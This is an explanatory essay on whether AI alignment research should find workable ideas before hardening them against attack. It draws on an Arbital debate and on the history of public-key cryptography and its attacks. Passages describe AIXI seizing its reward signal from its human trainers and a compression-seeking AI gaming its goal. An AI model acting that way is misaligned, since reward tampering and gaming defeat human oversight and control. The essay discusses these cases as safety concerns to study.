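# Whether safety research should find workable ideas before hardening them against attack

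## The proposal to find workable ideas first and attack them later

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers have long disagreed about what to do first. Some think a young field should start by finding workable ideas, meaning proposals that would do their job with acceptable drawbacks if nobody tried to defeat them. Others want adversarial hardening from the start, which means searching for ways a proposal can fail and repairing or replacing it until they can't find any more. They think most ideas about security are wrong, and that a researcher who doesn't attack an idea early can lose years to a bad one.

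Both sides argue from cryptography, the study of secure communication when someone hostile may be listening or interfering. Its best-known tool is encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a short piece of secret data, can read it. The University of Miami's *Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* uses "cipher" to mean a general mechanism for transforming text whose secrecy depends on such a key. With ordinary ciphers, the sender and receiver share one key and have to agree on it in advance. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested avoiding this with public-key cryptography, which uses different keys to lock and open a message. According to Nautilus' *The Cost of Cryptography*, Internet traffic could not be anywhere near today's volume without it. Ciphers are therefore only one part of cryptography, and part of the disagreement depends on that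 distinction.

The disagreement about which should come first was clearest on Arbital, a reference site where researchers explained alignment ideas in the mid-2010s and argued about them in the comments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, was the main author of Arbital's *AI safety mindset*. A copy survives on LessWrong, a discussion forum for the same community.

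### Presuming that every scheme fails

Yudkowsky started from what Bruce Schneier, who wrote the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, calls the "security mindset", the habit of asking how someone could make a design fail, whereas most engineers ask how to make it work. LessWrong's *Security Mindset* reprints Schneier's story about a toy ant farm that came without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card, and the company mailed the ants there. A friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anybody whose address he wrote down.

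Arbital relies mostly on two of Schneier's sayings. Schneier wrote that "anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break," and demanded that the inventor show what he has broken. It is hard to design an algorithm that nobody else can break, and Schneier held that only years of analysis by the best cryptographers can establish that someone has done so. Arbital also includes a confession by Philip Zimmermann, the creator of the encryption program PGP. As a student in the early 1970s, he devised a scheme that added a stream of pseudorandom numbers to the message, and believed that no intelligence agency could read the result. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in elementary codebreaking.

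Yudkowsky concluded from such cases that alignment researchers should presume every idea is flawed, including their own next one, until it has survived a sustained attack, and that they should do much of the attacking themselves. He also proposed judging people's expertise by their record of finding flaws that others can verify. MIRI had a small initiation along these lines, in which a new researcher wrote a simple program that would do something useful on a hypercomputer (an imaginary machine with unlimited computing power) or, failing that, one that would destroy the world. Senior colleagues then argued about what the program would really do.

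There is a logical point under the advice. Yudkowsky compared ordinary engineering and security, loosely, to two kinds of mathematical statement:

- Engineering: there exists a design *d* such that *d* works.
- Security: there exists a design *d* such that, for every attack *a* within the opponent's reach, *d* survives *a*.

Engineers can show that a bridge design works by building one bridge that stays up, but no number of failed attacks can prove that a system is secure, because the next attack may succeed. Each failed attack only makes the system's design somewhat more credible. This makes security harder to achieve and harder to confirm.

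Yudkowsky argued that AI poses the same problem even when a well-designed system has no wish to defeat its designers. A powerful system searches very hard for whatever scores best on its goal, so it finds options that the designers overlooked, much as a codebreaker would. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal description of an ideal agent that maximises a numerical reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would train the agent by controlling the signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could collect more reward by seizing the signal from them, and AIXI as specified prefers this. Yudkowsky was also pessimistic because most earlier attempts at AI safety had fallen short of a complete solution, and because nobody has built a smarter-than-human AI, whereas engineers have built many bridges.

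### The reply

A long comment under the page disputes the priority that follows from this. The archived copies print the comments without names or dates, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is a plausible author. The commenter calls the subject "AI control", a phrase familiar from *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, and describes disagreements with MIRI of the kind Christiano was known for. Nothing on the page confirms that he wrote it.

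The respondent begins by arguing that someone who recommends the security mindset often assumes, without saying so, that preventing attacks is worth the extra work. In most computer security, it is right to weigh the two this way, because a company already has a working product and can either spend more on protecting it or accept more risk.

The respondent argues that alignment was in a different position because no approach worked yet, even without an attacker. Some of the serious problems with existing approaches looked like deal-breakers. An approach might work only if AI development went in one particular and unlikely direction, or it might make AI systems 100 times as expensive to run. A developer facing that expense would probably run the cheaper system instead, so the safety method would protect nobody. Other problems were troubling mainly from the perspective of the security mindset.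 The comment gives no example of these, but another comment in the same thread, possibly by the same person, includes a possible one, the assumption that the standard training procedure may produce a malicious superintelligence whenever it produces something impressive. The respondent worked mostly on deal-breakers, and described MIRI's researchers as more interested in the security problems.

A researcher who postpones the security problems in order to remove a deal-breaker does no less work, and either defect could make the approach fail. Arbital describes the balance as one between "failing because of X" and "failing because of Y", where X is the deal-breaker and Y the security problem.

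Anyone who wants Y to come first therefore has to argue for it, and the respondent accepts two kinds of argument. The first is that the whole effort is doomed without further measures against Y, together with some account of how far the solution to Y depends on the solution to X. The second is that Y is a much more likely cause of failure, or a much easier one to fix. The respondent thought nobody had yet made either argument properly. The attempts mostly relied on predictions about AI progress, especially a very fast takeoff (a sudden jump from modest to overwhelming capability), which the respondent found implausible.

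Let *p* be the chance that an approach escapes its deal-breakers and *q* the chance that it then survives its security problems, so its chance of success is *pq*. If, to use invented numbers, *p* is 5% and *q* is 20%, the chance of success is 1%. Raising *p* by ten percentage points increases that to 3%, while raising *q* by ten points increases it only to 1.5%, so work on deal-breakers helps much more in this case. The argument from doom is that *q* is close to zero, so raising *p* achieves almost nothing. The argument from tractability is that a year of research raises *q* much more than it raises *p*.

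The sum also shows a possible weakness in the reply, which treats *p* and *q* as separate quantities that researchers can improve one after the other. If the cheap and practical designs are the ones that no later repair can make safe, raising *p* lowers *q*, and researchers spend the early years on ideas that the field will have to throw away. The respondent partly acknowledges this in a parenthesis, conceding that by then much of the argument was about whether a class of research problems was promising at all, or whether a more conservative approach would inevitably reject everything that came out of it.

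The respondent calls the disagreement with MIRI "relatively mild" and proposes to stay fairly unconservative about these concerns for now, then move towards the security mindset as the field starts to understand which approaches could work. The respondent thinks the same strategy would probably have suited the early days of cryptography, when the first task was to find the ideas needed for a plausible, practical infrastructure for secure communication.

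The comment gives no historical evidence for that guess, but one can check it against the history of cryptography and other fields that faced attackers. For each field, the relevant facts are what idea people had when serious attacks began, what the attacks contributed, how long the work took, and what the public was already using by then.

### Whether cryptography begins with breaking

Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* advises newcomers to computer security, cryptography and alignment to expose flaws in existing solutions before trying to solve whole problems. A commenter objected that modern cryptography does not work this way, except perhaps in cipher design. "We couldn't break it" is generally the best result anyone can hope for with a cipher, so skill at breaking is the only measure available. The commenter thought that "we can say much more" in the rest of cryptography and in alignment.

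A defender of the page replied that breaking a widely used system brings great prestige in computer security, and asked what else Schneier could have meant. The objector said they did not know Schneier's view. In the thread's last comment, the defender wrote that "computer security and cryptography begin by understanding how to break systems".

The defender's evidence concerns how people earn a reputation, whereas the objector is talking about the grounds a cryptographer can offer for trusting a scheme. Here "much more" presumably refers to security proofs, arguments that any break of a scheme would also solve a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard. The prestige of breaking schemes does not answer the objection, because a profession can give its prizes to breakers while its foundations come from people who define and build things. Yudkowsky's own longer page is closer to the objector's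 view than the thread suggests. In it, he praises cryptographers for keeping their schemes simple enough to reason about mathematically, and cites the probable difficulty of factoring large numbers as the kind of argument that has sometimes proved reliable. The objector is less convincing on alignment, having named no proposal that anyone could support with more than the fact that nobody had broken it.

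### Three things called adversarial testing

These exchanges are heated partly because participants use "attack" loosely. The word refers to at least three activities, which have different prerequisites.

The attack that takes the least work is a counterexample on paper. Hay's objection to AIXI is one example. It required a precise specification and some thought, and no machine could have run AIXI anyway, because it is uncomputable. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection when Juergen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI with the goal of compressing its sensory data better would take up science and art. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI could do far better by building devices that encrypt endless streams of zeros and then reveal the key, since data that looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing. Critics can raise such objections the day an idea is proposed, if the idea is exact enough.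 If it is vague, the proposer can always claim to have meant something else, which is one of Yudkowsky's reasons for wanting proposals in formal terms.

Attacking a built system reveals things that a description leaves out. In an imaginary case from Arbital, a builder writes a program that performs a dangerous action only on receiving a 20-character password, puts the computer in a fortress, and proves mathematically that the program can answer an incorrect guess only with "Nope". The proof is sound, but it does not cover how long the answer takes. The program compares the guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker tries each possible first character many times, averages out the network delays, keeps the character that takes longest to reject, and moves on to the next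 position. With 95 printable characters there are about 10^39 possible passwords, but this method needs only about 1,900 candidates, each timed repeatedly.

This is a break in the strict sense because it is a demonstrated attack that works within the stated threat model (the statement of what an attacker can see, do and spend). The builder had allowed outsiders to send guesses and receive replies, and anyone who receives a reply can time it. A cryptographer who knows of earlier timing attacks could predict this one from the description, but only a running system can show whether the signal can be detected through the noise of a real network. In 2003 researchers showed that it can, using a more complicated timing attack on web servers that used the encryption protocol SSL.

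Most AI systems built today are neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through a very large number of simple calculations, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers in those calculations to improve the outputs. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Because nobody writes its rules by hand, nobody can simply read off what it will do with a strange input, so an attacker has to try such inputs to find out. The Arbital exchange took place before language models were very useful, and nearly all of Yudkowsky's AI examples are proposed designs rather than built systems.

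Hardening before use takes more work than either of these, because it means finding failures and repairing them until no more turn up. It may also change the design. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, a security professional named Coral illustrates this with a computer's password file. A programmer with what Coral calls ordinary paranoia imagines a thief, hides the file, encrypts it, and hides the key somewhere else. Coral would rather have the computer store only a one-way hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The computer then compares that hash with the hash of whatever the user types. A thief who reads the file still has no password to type in, so the designer no longer has to assume that the file stays secret, which was the assumption most likely to fail.

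Hardening a system in this way means planning for the worst case, the most damaging situation the assumptions allow, however unlikely. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any bug that crashes it as a security flaw. Yudkowsky wanted the same standard for AI and proposed asking whether any given design would hurt people if it were all-knowing and all-powerful. If it would, the designers should change it, even when they are confident it will never have such power.

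With these activities separated, the respondent's proposal is to postpone work on failures that matter mainly in the worst case, and therefore most of the work of hardening. The proposal still requires looking for counterexamples on paper, because a deal-breaker is itself an objection that someone has to find. Even finding that a method costs a hundred times too much requires reading it critically.

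### Three claims about order

"Ideas first, attack later" is ambiguous in another way, since it can describe one idea, a whole field, or the run-up to a product.

Applied to a single idea, the proposal means that no one should try to break a new idea until it has had time to develop. Yudkowsky plainly rejected this. The respondent never asserted it, and Christiano, who may have been the respondent, later worked in nearly the opposite way on eliciting latent knowledge, with objections raised from the first day. A case for delaying criticism would need examples of good ideas that were abandoned because of early criticism, or of bad first versions that became good only because critics stayed away.

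The respondent was mainly concerned with how many people in a field should look for approaches that could work at all, and how many should worry about worst-case failures in the approaches at hand. Both can go on at once, as they do in the comment, where the respondent works on deal-breakers and MIRI works on the rest. How large each share should be, and when it should change, depends on the two quantities in the sum above. Researchers have not settled the question. A wiki page, *List of disagreements in AI safety*, includes among its open questions how far safety work will resemble the security mindset and how far it will be "lots of little engineering problems".

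Yudkowsky was most emphatic on the question of whether a system has to be hardened by the time people depend on it. In a second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral hears about a start-up that is building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its staff plan to start thinking about security once they have a prototype and a small pilot market, because they think nobody can secure a system before knowing what it will be. Coral accepts that an early security plan will turn out wrong, but wants one anyway because writing it down exposes the assumptions that the design depends on. Coral does not believe that robustness can be added afterwards, since every part that an attacker can reach, and every part that interacts with those, has to be built for it. For a new kind of system, Coral expects the careful version to take at least two years longer or 50% longer,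 whichever is less, and calls even that a very optimistic lower bound.

Coral makes an exception for products that handle no money or valuable data and can injure nobody. For these, fixing bugs as they turn up is probably the better use of limited resources. So how much hardening has to come before use depends on how much damage the first failure would do. Two people could agree entirely about method and still disagree about AI because they expect different first failures.

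The respondent's comment doesn't oppose hardening before deployment. But the plan is to change emphasis "once we start to understand the landscape" of workable approaches, which depends on what researchers know and isn't tied to a date or to what companies are selling in the meantime. Christiano later acknowledged this difficulty in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a post from June 2022, observing that humanity usually solves technical problems by iterating and fixing failures, and that disputes over method often end only when the failures become impossible to ignore. Christiano feared that companies would probably be able to build valuable AI products without having solved alignment, and that nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late.

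## Public-key encryption, 1974 to 2001

The respondent on Arbital guessed that early cryptographers were right to look for basic ideas first and worry about the strongest attackers later. Public-key encryption is the fairest test of that guess, because its inventors were attempting something that looked impossible, and cryptographers then spent two decades finding what the inventors had overlooked.

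An encryption scheme counts as a workable idea only if it withstands some attacker, since there would be no reason to encrypt messages if nobody else tried to read them. The weakest attacker is an eavesdropper, who can only listen and calculate. Hardening a scheme then means defending it against attackers who can do more, such as alter messages or get the recipient to decrypt something.

### Agreeing on a key in public

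In autumn 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a term paper on how two people who share no secret could agree on a key while someone listens to everything they send. The teacher could not understand the proposal or the rewritten version, and Merkle dropped the course but kept working on the problem (Diffie 1988, *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*).

Merkle published the solution four years later in *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels* (1978). It uses "puzzles", which are messages encrypted with a key short enough that anyone can find it by trying every possibility. Alice makes *N* puzzles, each containing a random identification number and a strong key, and sends them all to Bob. Bob picks one at random, solves it, and sends back its identification number. Alice looks up the strong key that goes with that number, so both now have the same key. An eavesdropper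 also sees the number, but can't tell which puzzle it came from without solving about half of them. If each puzzle takes about *N* steps to solve, Alice and Bob each do work proportional to *N*, while the eavesdropper's work is proportional to *N*².

Diffie worked out an example with a million puzzles and equipment that tries 10,000 keys per second. Sending the puzzles takes about a minute, and so does solving one. The eavesdropper has to try half a million keys on each of half a million puzzles, which takes 25 million seconds, or most of a year. That is a poor margin by cryptographic standards, since an opponent with a hundred such machines needs only three days. The margin is also hard to improve, because Alice and Bob have to do ten times as much work to make the eavesdropper's task a hundred times longer. In the respondent's terms, this was a deal-breaker. Merkle knew about the problem,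 and conjectured that another method could make the eavesdropper's work grow exponentially.

Martin Hellman found a candidate in May 1976. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) describes the scheme, which uses a public prime number *q* and a public base *a*. Suppose *q* is 11 and *a* is 2. Alice picks a secret exponent, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8. Bob picks 4 and sends the remainder of 2⁴ = 16 after division by 11, which is 5. Alice raises Bob's 5 to the power 3 and gets 125, which leaves a remainder of 4. Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power 4 and gets 4,096, which also leaves 4. They now share the number 4, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper has seen 8 and 5, but the only known way to work out the shared number from these is to recover one of the exponents. Recovering an exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem, and it appears to be very hard when *q* is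 large.

For a *q* of 200 bits (about 60 decimal digits), Diffie and Hellman estimated that a user needs at most 400 multiplications and an eavesdropper about 10³⁰ operations. They wrongly assumed that the best known method for finding exponents was close to the best possible. The idea still worked with longer numbers, and by 1988 Diffie was using a prime of about 1,000 bits to get the same margin.

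These researchers were not the first to think of public-key cryptography. McCurley (1998) noted in *Merkle, Diffie, Hellman* that, according to a paper the British government later declassified, J. H. Ellis conceived the idea in 1970 and Clifford Cocks invented a special case of the RSA system in 1973. But that work was secret, so these researchers had to start without it.

### RSA and three weaknesses

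Diffie and Hellman had also described a full public-key cryptosystem, in which anyone can encrypt a message with Alice's public key and only Alice can decrypt it, but they had no practical example. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT began working on the problem that autumn and continued for several months. Diffie reports that Rivest proposed approaches, Adleman attacked them, and Shamir remembered doing some of each. Other people later proposed some of the possibilities they had considered. In May 1977 they found the system now called RSA, after their initials.

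In *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1978), Rivest, Shamir and Adleman start with two secret primes. If Alice chooses 5 and 11, the public modulus *n* is their product, 55. Multiplying one less than each prime gives 4 × 10 = 40. Alice needs two exponents whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40, and 3 and 27 work, since 3 × 27 = 81. She publishes 55 and the encryption exponent *e* = 3, and keeps the decryption exponent *d* = 27 secret. To send her the message 2, Bob computes 2³ = 8. Alice raises 8 to the power 27, divides by 55, and gets the remainder 2. Anyone who can factor 55 can find 40 and then 27, so a real *n* has to be too long to factor. Rivest and colleagues recommended 200 digits, and estimated that the fastest known algorithm would take 3.8 billion years to factor a number that long.

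The toy key also has three weaknesses that have nothing to do with factoring:

- Equal messages give equal ciphertexts. Bob's 2 always becomes 8, and since the key is public, an eavesdropper can encrypt every likely message and see which one gives 8. If Bob can only be sending "buy" or "sell", a longer key doesn't help.
- The ciphertext 8 is an ordinary cube. The number 2³ is smaller than 55, so the division never changed it, and the eavesdropper can simply take the cube root.
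- Ciphertexts can be multiplied. An attacker who has intercepted 8 encrypts 3, which gives 27, and computes 8 × 27 = 216, which leaves 51 after division by 55. If Alice can be persuaded to decrypt 51, she gets 6, because the product of two encrypted messages is the encryption of their product. The attacker divides 6 by 3 and has Bob's message, although Alice never decrypted the 8 for anyone.

Rivest and colleagues had already ruled out the cube-root attack. They told users to choose new exponents whenever *e* is less than the base-2 logarithm of *n*, so that even the message 2, raised to the power *e*, exceeds *n* before the division. When *n* is 55, the logarithm is about 5.8, so their rule rejects an exponent of 3. They gave no such protection against guessing or multiplication.

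### The knapsack cipher

Merkle and Hellman had a rival system, which Merkle began developing in 1976. It uses the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. This is easy if each number is larger than the sum of the earlier ones. In Diffie's example, Alice's secret list is 171, 197, 459, 1191, 2410. If the total is 3798, it must include 2410, because the other four add up to only 2018. That leaves 1388, which must include 1191, and the remaining 197 is on the list.

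Alice disguises the list by multiplying each number by 2550 and keeping the remainder after division by 8443. The result, 5457, 4213, 5316, 6013, 7439, is her public key. To send the bits 01011, Bob adds the second, fourth and fifth numbers and sends 17665. Alice reverses the multiplication, gets 3798, and solves the easy problem. An eavesdropper faces what looks like the general knapsack problem, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently in every case. A real key would have a hundred numbers or more.

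Merkle was confident enough to offer $100 to anyone who could break the system, and Shamir did so in March 1982. He used new mathematical results by Hendrik Lenstra to calculate a multiplier and divisor that turn the public list back into an easy one. Any pair that does this will decrypt Alice's messages, even if it isn't the pair she used. A more careful choice of numbers at first seemed enough to repair the system, but other researchers soon extended the attack. At a conference that summer, Adleman's version of the attack solved a challenge on an Apple II in front of the audience. Merkle then offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a version of the system that repeats the disguise several times. He lost that money in 1984, when Ernest Brickell broke a system with forty rounds of disguise in about an hour on a Cray supercomputer.

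The respondent's opponents warn about cases like this, in which later attack eliminated an early idea. It's less clear that an attack-first policy would have eliminated it sooner, because the system had a bounty on it for almost six years and Shamir's method needed mathematics that was new in 1982. The field also didn't depend on this system, since RSA and Diffie-Hellman key exchange were based on other problems. In Diffie's account of the first commercial products, the products whose method he identifies use those two.

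### Whether the first authors postponed attack

Diffie remarked that he and Hellman expected a public-key cryptosystem to be hard to construct, and that "instead of attacking this problem in earnest" they went ahead and studied what such a system would make possible. "Attacking" here means trying to solve the problem, so the remark supports the respondent less directly than it seems to. They postponed building a system, but everything they did propose was examined for weaknesses at the same time.

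In their 1976 paper, Diffie and Hellman sorted attacks by what the codebreaker has: ciphertext alone, some messages together with their ciphertexts, or the ability to choose messages and see them encrypted. They recommended judging systems against the more formidable kinds, partly because these expose bad systems faster. They discarded one of their own ideas, encrypting a message by multiplying it by a large matrix, because encryption takes about *n*² operations and an attacker can invert the matrix in about *n*³, only *n* times as many. They also warned that the theory shows only that the knapsack problem is probably hard in the worst case, not how hard it is for any particular list of numbers, and Merkle's disguised lists turned out to be easy.

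The MIT group was just as critical. Rivest and colleagues wrote that the only available test of a scheme was "to see whether anyone can think of a way to break it", and examined the obvious attacks. They argued that finding the secret exponent is as hard as factoring *n*, admitted that they could not prove the same about every possible attack, and challenged readers to break the scheme. They also had to raise the length of the primes they recommended, from 40 digits in the first printing of their MIT report to 50 in the second and 100 in the third.

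The first public-key papers left stronger attackers for later. None of the three attacks listed in the 1976 paper lets the codebreaker choose ciphertexts and learn what they decrypt to. Diffie also admitted that the early work "glossed over" the need to check whose public key one has received. An attacker who can replace Alice's key with their own can read everything Bob sends her. The 1976 paper described protecting the public list of keys from tampering as crucial, but the point was accepted only after critics, some of them with a stake in the older methods, pressed it. The remedy was the certificate, a message in which a trusted authority signs a user's public key.

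This history fits the respondent's proposal fairly well, if the proposal is about emphasis. Merkle's puzzles were too inefficient to be practical, and for about three years researchers worked mainly on fixing that and left several worst-case problems for later. But the history fits poorly with any suggestion that designers worked without anyone attacking their ideas, since Adleman was attacking Rivest's before there was anything to publish.

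### Defining what a ciphertext must hide

The next advance came from a flaw in a scheme that the three inventors of RSA had devised for playing poker over the telephone with encrypted cards. Richard Lipton noticed that a player could work out one bit of information about a hidden card. The encryption was still hard to reverse, but that bit could give a player an advantage without reversing it.

In *Probabilistic Encryption*, first presented in 1982, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) took this as a sign that cryptographers had been requiring too little of encryption. A function can be hard to reverse for random numbers but easy for English sentences, or it can hide a message as a whole but reveal half of its bits. They replaced the requirement that a function be hard to reverse with a security definition, a precise statement of what an attacker must be unable to do. Under this definition, called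 semantic security, an attacker who sees the ciphertext must be no better at guessing any fact about the message than one who has not seen it, as long as both have only a realistic amount of computing time.

A scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext cannot meet that standard, so encryption has to involve chance. Goldwasser and Micali encrypted one bit at a time. With 55 as the modulus again, a 1 becomes a random choice from 1, 4, 9, 14, 16, 26, 31, 34, 36, 49, which are the remainders that square numbers leave, excluding multiples of 5 and 11. A 0 becomes a random choice from 2, 7, 8, 13, 17, 18, 28, 32, 43, 52, which are not such remainders but pass the simplest test for them. Someone who knows the factor 5 can tell the groups apart by dividing by 5, because numbers in the first group leave a remainder of 1 or 4 and those in the second leave 2 or 3. Nobody knows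 an efficient way to tell them apart for a large modulus without the factors. Goldwasser and Micali proved that anyone who could learn anything about a message could also tell the groups apart, so the scheme is secure if that problem is hard.

Goldwasser and Micali's scheme was impractical, since with a 200-digit modulus it turns every bit of the message into about 664 bits of ciphertext. Their lasting contribution was their definition of security, which doesn't obviously support either side of the Arbital dispute. It was a constructive idea, but they could hardly have found it without thinking about how earlier schemes leak.

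### The attacker who can ask for decryptions

The proof did not cover the multiplication trick. If the sender encrypts 0 as 7, an attacker can multiply 7 by the square 4 to get 28, which is also an encryption of 0. If the attacker can get 28 decrypted, they learn the bit, just as getting 51 decrypted reveals the RSA message. The scheme satisfies its definition of security, but that definition doesn't cover attackers who have access to decryptions.

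Cryptographers had known for some time that an attacker who could get chosen messages decrypted could be dangerous. In 1978 Michael Rabin produced a variant of RSA that encrypts by squaring, and proved that decrypting its messages is as hard as factoring. Diffie called this result a "two-edged sword". The proof shows how to factor the modulus *n* with the help of anyone who can take square roots modulo *n*, which the key's owner can do. Suppose an attacker squares 2 and asks the owner of the modulus 55 to decrypt 4. The possible roots are 2, 13, 42 and 53. If the owner answers 13, the attacker subtracts 2 and gets 11, one of the secret primes.

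Around 1990 cryptographers wrote definitions for this case too. In the strictest definition, the attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and must identify which one was encrypted. Before and after receiving it, the attacker may ask for the decryption of anything except that ciphertext. The scheme is secure against chosen-ciphertext attack if no attacker with realistic resources does noticeably better than a coin toss. Plain RSA fails this test because an attacker who receives the ciphertext 8 may still ask for the decryption of 51 and work out the message from the answer.

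In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Labs showed that this threat was realistic, even though few people would decrypt messages for an enemy. Web servers were revealing enough information to serve the same purpose. Their encryption protocol, SSL, used RSA with a padding format called PKCS #1, which puts two fixed bytes at the front of each block, followed by random bytes and then the secret. The random bytes fix two of the toy key's weaknesses, since equal messages now encrypt differently and the padded number is too large for an ordinary cube root, but the multiplication trick still works.

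Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* describes how to decrypt a recorded ciphertext by learning only one bit from each query to a server. The attacker multiplies the ciphertext by the encryption of a chosen number and sends the product to the server, which decrypts it and reports an error if the first two bytes are wrong, as they usually are. When they are right, the attacker knows that the chosen number times the secret block leaves a remainder within a narrow range, which excludes most of the values the block might have had. With a 1,024-bit key, about a million queries are enough to find the block. The attacker can then read the recorded connection without learning the server's private key.

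RSA's own company described the danger as limited. *RSA Material on PKCS#1 Crack* (1998) listed interactive products such as SSL servers as affected, and described secure e-mail and a protocol for card payments as not susceptible or already protected. The distinction makes sense, because a server automatically answers as many messages as strangers send, while a person reading e-mail would not answer a million. *Risks of Relying on Cryptography*, in Communications of the ACM, included the episode among several in which attackers broke a system without breaking its underlying mathematics. Its author recalls saying "That's cheating" when a National Security Agency employee described another such attack, and getting a look of astonishment in return.

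### A repair, and a gap in its proof

A better padding method already existed. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had published OAEP (optimal asymmetric encryption padding) in 1994, and the next version of the PKCS #1 standard adopted it in response to Bleichenbacher's attack. It works like this:

1. The sender adds a string of zeros to the message and draws a random number *r*.
2. A scrambling function stretches *r* to the length of the padded message, and the sender mixes the two together to get a block *s*.
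3. A second scrambling function shrinks *s* to the length of *r*, and the sender mixes that result with *r* to get a block *t*.
4. The sender joins *s* and *t* and encrypts them with RSA.

The recipient undoes the steps in reverse order and rejects the message if the zeros are missing. An attacker who multiplies ciphertexts changes *s* and *t* unpredictably, so the zeros are almost always wrong and the recipient's answer doesn't help the attacker. Bellare and Rogaway gave a proof that this protects against chosen-ciphertext attacks for any encryption function of RSA's general type. The proof treats the two scrambling functions as perfectly random, which no real function is.

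In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in Bellare and Rogaway's security proof for OAEP. Their central argument was that nobody can make a valid ciphertext without already knowing the message inside. That holds for an attacker who starts from nothing, but an attacker who has intercepted someone else's ciphertext might be able to change it into a related valid one. Shoup described a hypothetical encryption function for which this works, and showed that no proof of the usual kind could cover every function, as Bellare and Rogaway had claimed theirs did. RSA lacks the property that the counterexample needs. Shoup proved OAEP secure with RSA when the exponent is 3, and other cryptographers proved it for all exponents the same year.

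The proof had stood for seven years, and had supported a published standard for part of that time, before it was found to be wrong as stated. The scheme people were using nevertheless turned out to be sound. A more practical problem also surfaced in 2001. If software reveals the stage at which an OAEP decryption failed, attackers can decrypt messages with far fewer queries than Bleichenbacher needed. A security proof covers only the attacker and the implementation it assumes, so OAEP's proof does not cover software that leaks this information.

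The earlier worry about the respondent's reply was that efficient, practical ideas might be the ones nobody can make safe later. The knapsack cipher was one of these, but RSA could be made safe because its users could keep the central operation and replace the padding around it.

### What was in use, and who decided what mattered

People built and used public-key systems before researchers had defined security against chosen ciphertexts, and the earliest of these systems came before the definition of semantic security. Sandia National Laboratories announced an RSA circuit board in 1979, for sensors that would monitor a nuclear test ban. Around 1980 AT&T was using Diffie and Hellman's key exchange to protect signals within its telephone network, and the firm Racal-Milgo sold an encryption device that exchanged keys with RSA. Diffie noted that the device did not use signatures to check who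 was at the other end. The National Security Agency's new secure telephone also relied on public-key methods, and deliveries on an initial order of 75,000 began in November 1987.

Timing is a weaker excuse for SSL. By 1998 the definition was several years old and OAEP had been in print for four, but the people who wrote the standards had not used either.

Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, describes that gap from his own experience. He writes that theorists at MIT in the 1980s chose problems mainly for their beauty, and that at IBM he found practitioners dealing with problems he had never heard of. One concerned Kerberos, a login system built at MIT without any of MIT's cryptographers. Its designers had explained it in a play, in which a developer proposes one version after another and a friendly adversary defeats each of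 them, until the adversary runs out of objections. This dismayed Rogaway, who saw it as the method cryptographers had learned to avoid, because it shows only that one particular person failed to break the system. He and Bellare wanted to define the goal first and then prove that a protocol meets it.

Rogaway concludes more broadly that cryptography's standards reflect the tastes of the people in the field more than any fact about mathematics. Oded Goldreich, another prominent theorist, disagrees and regards cryptographic research as part of science. Rogaway's best evidence is what cryptographers chose to define. They took 15 years to adapt Goldwasser and Micali's definition to ordinary ciphers with a shared key, which he attributes more to lack of interest than to technical difficulty. When he and his colleagues did it in 1997, they assumed that encryption must use random numbers and need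 only protect privacy. But users also expected it to reveal tampering, and programmers kept generating the random numbers badly. Between 2000 and 2006, his group therefore wrote a different definition that covers tampering and requires only a counter that never repeats instead of random numbers.

His argument is weaker for the breaks. Once Shamir had a method for undoing the knapsack cipher's disguise, the cipher was insecure regardless of which problems theorists preferred. But his argument does affect how to read the dates. If theorists left some problems alone for 15 years because they found others more attractive, the time from Merkle's puzzles to Shoup's correction is a poor measure of how long the hardening had to take.

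## Ciphers and standards competitions, where surviving attack is the main evidence

The objector on Arbital who denied that cryptography begins with breaking allowed that cipher design might be an exception. That exception fits block ciphers, which encrypt a fixed number of bits at a time with a key that the sender and recipient share. Public-key systems are slow, so people mainly use them to agree on a key and then do most of the encryption with a block cipher.

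Public-key schemes such as RSA depend on mathematical problems with a convenient structure, of which cryptographers have found only a handful. A block cipher doesn't need this structure, and its designers deliberately make the cipher messy. The Cryptography Engineering blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) compares their work to dragging a tractor into quicksand and then burying it under cement.

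A block cipher's messy design gives a codebreaker no neat structure to exploit, but it usually also leaves the designer without a simpler hard problem on which to base a security proof. Biham and Shamir complained in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that the designs of many ciphers rested on "ad-hoc heuristic arguments, with no theoretical justification". Most of the evidence that a block cipher is secure therefore comes from skilled people's failed attempts to break it.

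### An attack that IBM kept secret

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and a central computer. Without encryption, a thief could record the message that authorises a payment and replay it until the machine was empty. In response, an IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the team, explained the design in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

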